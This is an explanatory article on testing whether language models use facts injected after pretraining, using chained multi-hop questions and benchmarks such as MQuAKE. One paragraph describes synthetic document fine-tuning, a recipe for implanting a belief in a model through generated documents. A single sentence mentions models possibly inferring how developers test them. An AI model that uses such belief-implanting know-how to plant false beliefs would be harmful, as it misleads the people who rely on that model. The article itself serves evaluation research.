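# Multi-hop questions as a test of whether language models use newly injected facts

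## Injected facts, recall questions and chained questions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. During pretraining, its original training on a very large body of writing, it learns many facts and stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of those facts are wrong and others go out of date, but repeating the whole training to correct them is far too expensive. Researchers have therefore developed ways to give a model new facts after pretraining, called injected facts. The obvious way to test whether an injection worked is to ask the model for the fact. However, a model can pass that test and still answer as though nothing had changed when the fact is only one step toward the answer. Multi-hop questions, which chain two or more facts, test for this problem.

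### Facts, edits and chains

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). This example comes from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, for models with injected facts. The paper writes an edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where a new object replaces the old one and the subject and relation stay the same. The British example becomes (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). Liz Truss, who held the office for seven weeks between the two, does not appear because the benchmark compares two snapshots of Wikidata, a free database of facts, from April 2021 and April 2023.

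A recall question tests a single triple. It presents the subject and relation as a question or an unfinished sentence, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and the evaluator compares the model's output with the object.

A chain is a list of triples, ⟨(s₁, r₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ)⟩, in which each object is the subject of the next triple (oᵢ = sᵢ₊₁). Before the edit, the chain (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson), (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson) answers the question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as head of government, so the chain now leads to Akshata Murty. The right answer changes even though the edit adds no fact about a marriage. Each fact in the chain is a hop, and *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures the depth of a question by the number of facts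 a model must combine to answer it.

In a two-hop chain, the head entity is the one that appears in the question, here the United Kingdom. The bridge entity, Rishi Sunak, links the two hops, and the answer entity is Akshata Murty. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) defines the bridge entity by treating relations as functions. In its notation the answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)), here spouse(head of government(United Kingdom)). The question describes Sunak only as "the British Prime Minister", so the model has to identify him from that description before it can identify his spouse.

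The position of the edit in the chain matters. The spouse question involves a first-hop edit, because the edited fact comes before an unedited one and its new object serves only as the bridge between them. In "Who leads the government of the country whose capital is London?", the edited fact comes last, so the answer is Rishi Sunak, the same words that the injection supplied. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, scores first-hop edits separately for this reason.

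### Ways of injecting a fact

**Targeted weight edits** change a small, chosen part of the network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part to edit in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its representation of the subject, which usually made the model get the answer wrong. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the right answer back. Feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last token (word or word-piece) of the subject's name, mattered most.

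Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one such module as a lookup table that maps a key vector for the subject to a value vector for what the model recalls about it. For the British edit, ROME would compute the key k\* for "United Kingdom" and search for a value v\* that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rishi Sunak". It would then replace W with a matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk\* = v\*, changing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

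ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can insert thousands of facts together and spreads each change over several layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). *AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), adds protection for facts that should not change. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P chosen so that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, where W is the layer's original weight matrix and K₀ holds the keys of the facts to preserve. The layer's output for those keys then stays the same however large the edit. But K₀ is an estimate from a sample, typically 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and the protection has limits in practice. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found stable performance up to 3,000 successive edits and a decline after about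 5,000. MEND, which also appears in many comparisons, trains a second network to convert an ordinary training update into an edit.

**Fine-tuning on sentences** continues the model's training on text that states the new fact. Testers often add paraphrases so that the model does not learn only one wording. Shi trains on the edit sentence and six paraphrases, and adjusts only a small set of add-on weights for each edit. In the main experiment of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans rephrase every question-and-answer pair 30 times.

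**Synthetic document fine-tuning** trains a model on many generated documents that treat the injected fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for documents of each type, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers begin each document with a tag that they exclude from the training loss, and they mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated queries. Their standard recipe uses 40,000 of each kind of text for a single fact.

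**Supplying the new fact in the prompt** does not change the model's weights. In the simplest version, the tester writes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak" above the question. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, in which a search component selects examples for the prompt. Some examples state or reword the change (Brazil's official language becomes Spanish), and others show a related fact that should not change (the example for Canada still gives English).

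The new facts can also be stored outside the model. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed along with their benchmark, has the model split a chained question into subquestions and draft an answer to each. It then retrieves the closest stored edit and has the model check the draft against it. In the running example, the model might first draft "Boris Johnson". The stored edit contradicts this, so the model changes the draft to "Rishi Sunak", and the next subquestion is about Sunak's spouse. All these methods require the model to process extra text for every question.

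### Recall, paraphrase and locality

Before chained questions came into use, researchers judged an injection mainly by three checks.

| Check | Question after the edit | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording ("efficacy") | The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is … | Rishi Sunak |
| Paraphrase ("generalization") | Who leads the British government? | Rishi Sunak |
| Locality ("specificity") | Who is the Prime Minister of Canada? | The same answer as before the edit |

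The top two rows both contain recall questions. Testing locality shows whether the model answers them correctly only because it has learned to say "Rishi Sunak" whenever a question mentions a prime minister.

Meng and colleagues used different standards for an effective edit on two datasets. On zsRE, a set of question-and-answer pairs, the new object had to be the model's top prediction. On CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 deliberately false facts (for example, that Pierre Curie specialized in medicine), it only had to be more probable than the old object. A model can meet this looser standard and still output a third answer, so scores of 99% on the two datasets are not equivalent.

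The choice of locality questions matters at least as much. When Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on randomly chosen unrelated facts, every editing method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model, so the scores were little help in distinguishing careful edits from destructive ones. Questions about neighbouring subjects were more useful. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning of GPT-J succeeded on every edit in its original wording but got nearly 90% of the neighbouring questions wrong. ROME, on GPT-2 XL, scored 100% on the original wording, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours, where the unedited model scored 78.1%.

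ROME does very well on these measures, but its inventors pointed out that its edits work in only one direction. Teaching a model which city the Space Needle is in does not teach it to name the Space Needle when asked about that city, so changing both takes two edits. This was an early sign that ROME changes something narrower than the fact itself.

### Direct answers and chain of thought

A tester can ask a chained question in two ways, and the results can differ enormously. Balesni and colleagues told their models either to answer "step by step", which is called chain of thought, or to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". In the running example, a model answering step by step would write that the British Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak, and then that Rishi Sunak is married to Akshata Murty. Once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", the second hop is an ordinary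 single-fact question about him.

When a model answers directly, it doesn't write out the bridge. It has to work out the bridge internally before it produces the first word of the answer, so researchers call this latent or implicit reasoning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) places this reasoning within a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network's layers.

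Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer by default, so a test of direct answers has to switch that off, as Detkov and colleagues did with the 15 open models they examined. The right format depends on what the tester wants to know. Chain of thought is closer to how people use these models, and it shows whether a model can use the new fact when it reasons before answering. Direct answers are a harsher test of whether the model has connected the fact to the rest of what it has learned.

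### Where the test came from

Researchers compared chained questions with their separate hops before they used the comparison to test injected facts. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family of models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found that the models often answered both single-hop questions correctly but failed the question that combined them. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of chained questions that a model gets wrong among those whose separate hops it can answer.

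The gap is smaller in larger models but does not disappear. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that across four two-step tasks it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement from 70 to 405 billion parameters. Models that write out their reasoning had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, but the difference was smaller for DeepSeek, at 41% for its ordinary model and 31% for its reasoning model. The measure excludes questions whose hops the model cannot answer, so missing knowledge does not explain these failures. Karmim and colleagues saw direct composition fail in a controlled setting even where accuracy on the single facts had reached 97%.

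All of this work concerned facts that the models had learned in pretraining. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) injected new facts by giving models a one-sentence definition of something new to them, then tested inferences from it. One definition introduced *Dracula* as a drama horror television serial, and the model had to complete "Dracula makes me feel" from options that included "scared" and "athletic". Fine-tuning GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the definitions raised its accuracy on these hand-written items from 34.1% to 57.7%. Placing the definition in the prompt instead raised it to 60.0%.

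On real sentences from Wikipedia, fine-tuning helped much less than putting the definition in the prompt. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right words, only from 38.8 to 36.8, while the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. Fine-tuning helped mostly where the definition contained the words of the answer, and Onoe and colleagues concluded that reproducing an injected fact is much easier than drawing inferences from it. However, many of the Wikipedia sentences contain details that nobody could infer from a definition, so a model that fails to supply them has not necessarily failed to use the fact.

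A chain of triples removes that ambiguity, because the edit and the unedited facts together determine the new answer. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from such chains, each with two to four hops and one or more edits. They found that models that recalled their edits almost perfectly still failed most of the chained questions. Shi treats "two-hop curse", "ripple effects", "multi-hop editing failures" and "knowing–using gap" as names for this same failure, so a literature search needs all four terms.

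## Why a correct answer to a chained question is stronger evidence than recall

A recall question asks a model for exactly what the injection trained it to produce. The main weight-editing methods change the network in different ways, but Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, point out that they share the primary objective of raising the probability of the new object after a prompt that names the subject and relation. A model that has learned only to continue "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Rishi Sunak" will answer the recall question correctly, but so will a model that can also reason from the fact, and a tester cannot distinguish them by the recall score alone.

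### How a learned link passes recall questions

Paraphrased questions are a little harder, but they still test recall. "Who leads the British government?" still mentions Britain and its leadership, and the right answer is still the injected string. If the edit has linked similar wording to "Rishi Sunak", the model can pass every paraphrase the tester writes.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how little of a prompt an edited model may use to recall a new fact. The researchers applied nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model then had to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", for which "English" is now a wrong answer. On three of the four datasets, the edited Llama models still completed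 such negated prompts with the new object 52% to 89% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the models on negated sentences and tested them on the versions without "not", the models gave the object that the training sentence had ruled out 67% to 92% of the time on the same three datasets.

The paper overstates its result when it describes a collapse on all four datasets. On the fourth, the Llama models gave the new object after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time. But a simpler check without negation also supports the paper's finding. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, Qwen completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new object, but when Liu and colleagues turned those sentences into statements and asked whether they were true, it answered correctly only 37.3% of the time.

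### What a first-hop edit adds

With a first-hop edit, the string the model learned is a wrong answer to the chained question. The injected text pairs "United Kingdom" with "Rishi Sunak" and never mentions Akshata Murty, so nothing in the training made her name a more likely answer to a question about the British Prime Minister's spouse. A model that has learned only to link the country with the new name will probably answer "Rishi Sunak" if the link takes effect and "Carrie Johnson" if it does not. To answer "Akshata Murty", the model has to use the new object, "Rishi Sunak", as the subject of a second lookup.

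Zhang and colleagues measured how editing changes the probability that a model answers a chained question with the injected object itself. One of their edits made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the chained question asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On questions of this kind, a ROME edit raised the average probability GPT-J gave the injected object from 0.27% to 41%. The probability of the correct answer also rose, from 5% to 18%, while that of the old answer fell from 13% to 4%. The edits therefore carried over to the chained questions to some extent, but their largest effect was to make the model more likely to answer with the injected object, such as Steve Jobs when the question asked for a college.

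When the edited fact is the last hop, a correct answer doesn't rule out recall, because the learned string is itself the answer. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J with ROME in a single early layer and then tried writing the same fact into six layers.

| Measure | One layer | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with a first-hop edit, correct | 28.3% | 23.3% |
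| Chains with a last-hop edit, correct | 3.9% | 39.8% |
| Average of the two | 16.1% | 31.6% |
| Neighbouring facts preserved (CounterFact) | 76.3% | 17.0% |

All of the gain in the average comes from last-hop edits. A model that had started giving the injected object in reply to almost any related question would produce the same pattern, and the collapse in performance on neighbouring facts suggests that this is at least part of what happened. The extra copies may also have contributed, as the paper argues, by giving the model more possible routes through the chain.

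A question worded as a chain may still be answerable in one step. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that 35% of the bridge-entity questions it examined in a reading-comprehension dataset needed only a single hop. A correct answer to a chained question is stronger evidence than recall only if the model could not have reached the answer another way.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements about invented people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked about real attributes of that person's favorite language, such as its creator, Martin Odersky. No pretraining text could have connected the fictional woman with Odersky, so the model had to combine the two facts or guess. The models answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out any steps, clearly above chance, and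 Balesni and colleagues call this "definitive evidence" of latent two-hop reasoning. A model can guess a single release year or capital city, so the evidence is the score over many questions.

### Reading the combinations

To interpret an answer to a chained question, a tester also needs the same edited model's answers to the recall question and to the second-hop question with the bridge named explicitly, as in "Who is Rishi Sunak married to?" The table applies to first-hop edits.

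| Recall | Second hop | Chain | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Known | Passed | The model used the injected fact, unless it had a shortcut or guessed |
| Passed | Known | Failed | The model did not carry the fact through to this answer, for reasons still open |
| Passed | Not known | Failed | Nothing about use, because the model lacked the other fact |
| Passed | Not known | Passed | A guess, a shortcut, or a badly worded second-hop question |
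| Failed | Either | Failed | The injection probably did not take, and the chain adds little |
| Failed | Either | Passed | A guess, a shortcut, or a badly worded recall question |

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports instances of the last row, in which models answered two-hop questions correctly despite getting the sub-questions wrong. It also reports that in up to 18% of cases, a model answered both sub-questions correctly but got the two-hop question wrong.

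A failure is harder to interpret than a clean pass because it has more possible explanations. The model may not know the second hop. In the experiment with fictional people, Llama 3 knew only about 65% of the real-world facts that the questions relied on. The model may also have an old shortcut that links the British Prime Minister directly to Carrie Johnson. Or the edit may have damaged the fact it was supposed to leave alone. GPT-J answered the unedited first hop correctly 74.9% of the time when He and colleagues edited the last hop in one layer, but only 50.1% of the time when they edited six layers. The tester should therefore check the unedited hop both before and after the edit.

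A model that answers a chained question incorrectly may still have used the injected fact and then failed at a later step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models retrieved the bridge entity correctly but their later layers often did not use it. The output is the same as if the model could only repeat the fact, but describing the failure that way would be wrong.

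### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model uses an injected fact or only repeats it, and has confirmed that the model knows the second hop. After each result, the tester multiplies the odds of "used" against "only repeated" by

P(result | used) / P(result | only repeated).

All the probabilities below are invented.

| Result | If the model uses the fact | If it only repeats it | Ratio | Belief in "used" afterwards |
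|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall passed | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Recall passed, then chain passed | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% |
| Recall passed, then chain failed | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | 39% |

Passing the recall question raises the tester's belief that the model uses the fact from 50% to 51%, because models that use the fact and models that merely repeat it both nearly always pass. Passing the chained question then raises that belief to 95%, because a model that uses the fact passes 40% of the time and one that merely repeats it almost never does. Failing the chained question would instead lower the belief only to 39%, because a model that uses the fact still fails 60% of the time.

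The result depends on the assumed success rates, which can be changed one at a time. If a model that uses the fact would answer 90% of chains correctly, the probability that the tested model uses it falls to about 10% after a failure. If the edit is a last-hop edit, and a model that only repeats the fact gets 30% of chains right by saying the injected object, a pass raises that probability to only 58%. With the original numbers, ten failures in a row would lower it below 1%, but only if the failures were independent. They rarely are, because ten questions about one edit test the same model and often the same weakness.

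### People miss consequences too

One objection to the test is that people also fail to draw conclusions from what they know, and nobody infers that they only repeat it. Psychologists have measured this failure with similar tests. In *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026) showed adults pairs of facts a few sentences apart, such as that the capybara is the world's largest rodent and that the world's largest rodent lives in savannas, then asked questions that required both. The study was about brain stimulation, and participants who received no real stimulation averaged 12 correct answers out of 30 in one experiment and 14 in the other. In the first experiment, people who had noticed that the facts were related scored about 16, compared with 11 for those who had not.

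In the closest human parallel to a first-hop edit, a person combines a new fact with one they already know. Cronin-Golomb and Bauer (2022), in *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions*, had students read online museum exhibits, including one showing that the mineral azurite is blue, and asked them what color yellow paint would turn if mixed with azurite. They also asked students to recall facts stated in the exhibits and to draw conclusions from two such facts. Recall was the easiest of the three tasks.

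These results support half of the objection. A person or a model can have a fact and miss a consequence of it, so one failed chain does not prove that the fact is absent or inert. But the gap between recall and use in people is also a reason to test the two separately. A correct answer to a chained question means much the same for people and models, provided they could not have reached it without using the facts. Varga and Manns (2021), in *Delta-modulated cortical alpha oscillations support new knowledge generation through memory integration*, discarded one of their 30 fact pairs because people answered its question equally well whether or not they had seen both facts.

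The comparison with people also has limits. In the capybara experiment, each word was on the screen for half a second and each fact appeared once, so people probably failed some questions because they had forgotten the facts. Edited models, however, fail chained questions even though they recall the edited facts almost perfectly.

### Models that compose poorly in general

The other, more serious objection is that models often fail to combine even facts they learned in pretraining. This compositionality gap lowers the chain score whether or not the injection worked.

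The size of this problem varies widely between models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly pretrained models the birth years of three people, paired each with another person born in the same year, and asked when someone in the second group was born. All the information was in seven short sentences. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The three large open models for which Detkov and colleagues report detailed results followed every two-hop chain placed in the prompt, even among sixteen decoys. When the same models had to rely on memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, although they could recall every fact involved.

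An own-knowledge baseline asks the unedited model the same kind of chain with its original facts. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every hop, and the unedited model still answered just 40.5% of them. After ROME edits it answered 7.4%. The edits don't account for the whole failure rate of more than 90%, because the model already failed about 60% of these chains with its own facts. Only the drop from 40.5% to 7.4% needs another explanation. A fair comparison uses the same model and answer format for both measurements, and keeps the facts in the same place (weights or prompt).

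Even then, the baseline is a demanding standard for a new fact. Some of the model's successes with old facts may not involve a chain. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 3B could give the birth year of a film's director with no detectable trace of the director in its internal states. The model has also had more practice combining old facts. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and added material that combined facts about some of them. With the more successful kinds of added material, the models correctly answered 54% to 76% of new two-hop questions about those people. For people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% whatever the researchers added.

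An injected fact usually arrives on its own, so it starts out closer to the facts in those plain biographies. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models need exposure to combined facts in pretraining to compose facts directly. The 20% success rate with fictional people is consistent with this, because the bridge there was a real entity, such as Scala, that the model had probably seen in many combinations. When an edited model falls short of its baseline, the cause may therefore be the difficulty of connecting any newly learned fact rather than the injection method.

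### What a pass leaves open

A model that uses an injected fact to answer a two-hop question may still fail to use it in a longer one. In tests by Detkov and colleagues, accuracy from memory was at most 12% on questions that needed four or more facts, even when every fact was known.

A correct answer to a chained question also doesn't show that the model will use the fact when nobody asks about it. The question names the head entity and spells out the relations, which specifies what to look up. A model drafting a guest list for a state dinner has no such cue, so it could put Carrie Johnson on the list even if it answers the spouse question correctly. Balesni and colleagues also urge caution in applying two-hop results to AI safety concerns, such as whether a model might work out how its developers are testing it. The facts needed for that may already be in the prompt, or be much more prominent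 in the model's weights than trivia about programming languages, so success or failure on trivia is an uncertain guide to whether the model could do it.

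## Choosing the facts and building the chains

The choice of facts largely determines what a chained question can show. Many later papers reuse MQuAKE, so its construction is a good guide to how researchers choose facts and what they can overlook.

### From Wikidata to a question

Zhong and colleagues kept 37 Wikidata relations, such as spouse, employer and headquarters location, and the 20% of entities linked most often in Wikipedia articles, because models recall facts about common entities more reliably. They drew chains of two, three or four facts from this smaller graph, using seven rules to keep the questions natural. For example, a chain could not loop back on itself or use the same relation twice, and a country could be an object only in the last two hops.

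They then dropped every chain that contained a fact GPT-J could not recall. To test recall, they wrote a question for each relation, such as "Who is the developer of SteamOS?", and first showed the model eight solved examples so that it would answer in the right format. Another model, Vicuna-7B, could recall every fact in only 62.4% of the chains before any editing, so a tester with a different model has to run the filter again.

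In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They also required both models to answer the whole chained question correctly with the old facts. This stricter filter makes failures after the edit easier to interpret, because both models could answer every chain before it. But it also selects the chains that are easiest for the models.

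To create an edit, Zhong and colleagues replaced the object of one or more facts with another object that occurs with the same relation, such as one city with another. They then followed the chain from the new object and discarded the edit if the chain could not be completed, if GPT-J could not recall one of the unedited facts in the new chain, or if the answer stayed the same. The last check rules out edits such as changing a person's citizenship from France to Germany when the question asks for the continent, because a model could answer correctly without using the edit.

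ChatGPT wrote three questions for each chain. Its prompt gave the head entity and the relations but replaced the later entities with placeholders to keep the bridge entities out of the questions. The questions still need checking. For example, one chain runs from watchOS through Apple, Tim Cook and the United States to Washington, D.C., but one of its three questions asks in which city the CEO of watchOS's developer holds citizenship, which leaves out the step from the country to its capital.

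The example that Zhong and colleagues use to present the dataset has three hops and two edits.

| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| That person's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| That employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The middle fact changes without an edit, because Wikidata already lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer, and GPT-J had to recall this for the chain to stay in the dataset. The correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. But "Beijing" is also the object of the second edit, so the model has already been edited to output that word. With the first edit alone, the answer would be Glasgow, which does not appear in the sentence "WALL-E was created by James Watt".

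The finished benchmark has a counterfactual part, MQuAKE-CF, and a part with real changes, MQuAKE-T.

| Chain length | MQuAKE-CF | With one edit only | Revised subset of MQuAKE-CF | MQuAKE-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4,879 | 2,454 | 1,135 | 1,421 |
| Three hops | 2,535 | 855 | 1,136 | 445 |
| Four hops | 1,804 | 446 | 729 | 2 |
| Total | 9,218 | 3,755 | 3,000 | 1,868 |

Zhong and colleagues ran their own counterfactual experiments on the subset of 3,000 and recommend it to others. They revised it in September 2024 to remove conflicts between edits. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that these conflicts had made the listed answers wrong in 998 chains. The older version has 1,000 chains of each length, and *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) still gives those counts. Two papers that report results on "MQuAKE-CF-3K" may therefore have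 used different questions.

### Real, false and invented facts

Counterfactual edits are easy to produce in large numbers, and a model is very unlikely to have learned from pretraining that the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. But such edits can be implausible. Gao and colleagues found edits in MQuAKE-CF that put Germany in Africa, made Harrisville the capital of the United States, or married people who lived centuries apart. They removed these, along with the chains that failed their filter, and kept 341 edited facts. They also note that the new object is usually a real entity that the model has already learned something about. One edit can therefore be harder to use than another simply because the model has learned less about the new object.

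Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE-T by comparing the 2021 and 2023 Wikidata snapshots, but most of the differences did not reflect real events. For example, the *Encyclopédie* had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". The researchers therefore picked by hand six relations in which a change was most likely to be real, mainly relations about who holds a position. Someone might want to inject facts like these, and they fit with the other facts the model has learned.

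Real updates soon stop being useful as a test, though. Zhong and colleagues left Vicuna-7B out of this part of their experiments because its training data might already include the changes. Most current models have the same problem. Rishi Sunak left office in July 2024, so the British edit would now replace a newer fact with an older one. A tester needs changes that happened after the model's training data ends, and there may not be many. The 382 MQuAKE-T chains that passed Gao and colleagues' filter depend on only 38 new facts, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of questions.

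Gao and colleagues used those chains to build FictBio, which combines a plausible event with an invented person. The new South Korean head of state is Min-jun Choi instead of Yoon Suk-yeol, and a language model wrote a short biography of him. The pretraining data can't link this Min-jun Choi to the office, but it also contains no other facts about him, which limits the questions a tester can ask.

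Another option is to invent the head entity and keep the bridge entity real, as in the example of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Scala. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 facts about fictional people. For each dataset, they asked about two to four attributes of the real entities. The test is cleaner because the model has no old answer to give, but success does not show that a method can replace a fact the model already believes, which is one of the main difficulties of a real update.

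Models can still answer some questions correctly by guessing. Shi asked two models this benchmark's questions before teaching them anything about the people, and the models answered 8% and 9% correctly. A tester should measure this rate and compare later scores with it rather than zero.

If both facts in a chain are invented, a model can't have learned either one in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues generated 693 such chains. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are odd because the researchers chose ones that Llama 3 encodes as a single token. For 450 chains, they trained the models on both the separate facts and the chained questions, to give them practice in combining facts. For the other 243, they trained only on the separate facts and kept the chained questions for the test.

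This design gives the tester the most control over what the model has seen, but it is the furthest from ordinary use. The model has to combine two facts it learned only in fine-tuning, with no other knowledge of the people or places. Balesni and colleagues warn that failures in such artificial set-ups can be a poor guide to a model's abilities elsewhere, and their own models did much better when one of the two facts was real. A pass on a wholly invented chain is therefore strong evidence, but a tester can infer little from a failure about how the model would handle a real update.

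Benchmarks can also mix facts that contradict the model's knowledge with facts that are new to it. In *MIRAGE*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) built 3,100 chained questions, of which 2,639 involve a contradiction and 461 involve something new. The new facts are all about invented countries and their capitals, such as Nolvar, the capital of Fyldros, while the contradictions cover finance, healthcare, sports and other subjects. A difference in scores between the two groups could therefore come from the subject matter. To isolate the effect of novelty, a tester would need to use the same relations for both groups.

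### Which hop to edit

He et al. show how the same question, "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", can test a first-hop or a last-hop edit. Before any edit, the answer is the United Arab Emirates.

| | First-hop edit | Last-hop edit |
|---|---|---|
| Injected fact | The tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower | The Burj Khalifa is in Spain |
| Fact the model must already know | The Eiffel Tower is in France | The tallest building in the world is the Burj Khalifa |
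| Correct answer | France | Spain |

As in the example of the Prime Minister's spouse, only the first-hop edit requires a second lookup. After that edit, the model can't succeed by repeating "Eiffel Tower", because the answer must be a country. After the second-hop edit, it can answer "Spain" without working out which building is the tallest, because it has just learned to give that answer when asked where a building is.

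This distinction greatly affects published scores. Shi found that 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases drawn from the revised subset (which Shi calls MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2) end in the injected object. After plain fine-tuning, models correctly answer 81% to 89% of these questions. On a separate set of 213 first-hop edits, they answer about 30%, compared with 51% to 54% for the unedited models on the original chains. Qwen2.5 7B scored 71% overall after fine-tuning, but its score was that high only because four fifths of the questions were of the easier kind.

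The average in Shi's paper doesn't show how the model failed on individual questions. For example, after the fine-tuned model learned that the band the Fireballs came from England, it was asked to name the head of state of the band's country of origin and answered "England".

The imbalance follows from the way MQuAKE samples its edits. About half of its two-hop chains have edits to both facts, and all of these end in an injected object. Last-hop edits are also more common among chains with a single edit. He and colleagues tested 359 last-hop edits and 240 first-hop edits, which together match the 599 two-hop chains with one edit in the revised subset. This is probably because a last-hop edit needs no further fact, while a first-hop edit passes the checks only if the new object has the relation that the next hop needs and GPT-J can recall that fact.

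The same problem affects FictBio. Its standard questions come from MQuAKE-T and rely on real-world facts for every hop except the edited one. No real-world fact starts from an invented office-holder, so that person has to be the answer. Gao and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning on recall questions, Qwen3-32B answered 86.5% of FictBio's chained questions directly. That figure is within the range Shi reports for last-hop edits, and it is weak evidence of whether the model can reason from the new fact.

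Last-hop edits are hard for some methods, however. AlphaEdit ties its change to the subject of the edited fact, which in a last-hop edit is the bridge, and the question does not name it. In Shi's tests, three models edited with AlphaEdit answered 30% to 58% of the questions correctly when only the first hop was edited, but 6% to 12% when only the second was. A low score on last-hop edits can therefore show that a model does not retrieve the new fact unless the question names its subject.

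To test whether a model uses an injected fact, the tester should edit an earlier hop and leave the final fact unchanged, however long the chain is. Last-hop edits are still worth including if the tester reports their scores separately. Even with a first-hop edit, a paraphrase can introduce the answer into the training text, as happened in 31 of Shi's 213 questions.

### Relations with several valid answers

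A chain of triples gives a single answer only if each relation has a single object. MQuAKE includes relations such as child, employer and country of citizenship, and a person can have several of each. In one of Shi's examples, the edit made the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and models were asked for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship. One edited model answered "Russian". The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the edit is consistent with her keeping her Russian citizenship.

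The simplest remedy is to edit relations that allow only one object at a time, such as head of government or place of birth. For other relations, the injected text can state that the new fact replaces the old one. If the new fact is meant to add to the old ones, the old objects should remain correct. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) treats a newly added sibling this way.

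Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, make sets of objects part of the benchmark. They criticize earlier chained questions for following a single line of one-to-one facts and for testing only substitutions. In their 11,924 questions, an edit changes a set of objects O into O′, adding the objects in O′ \ O, deleting those in O \ O′ and retaining those in O ∩ O′.

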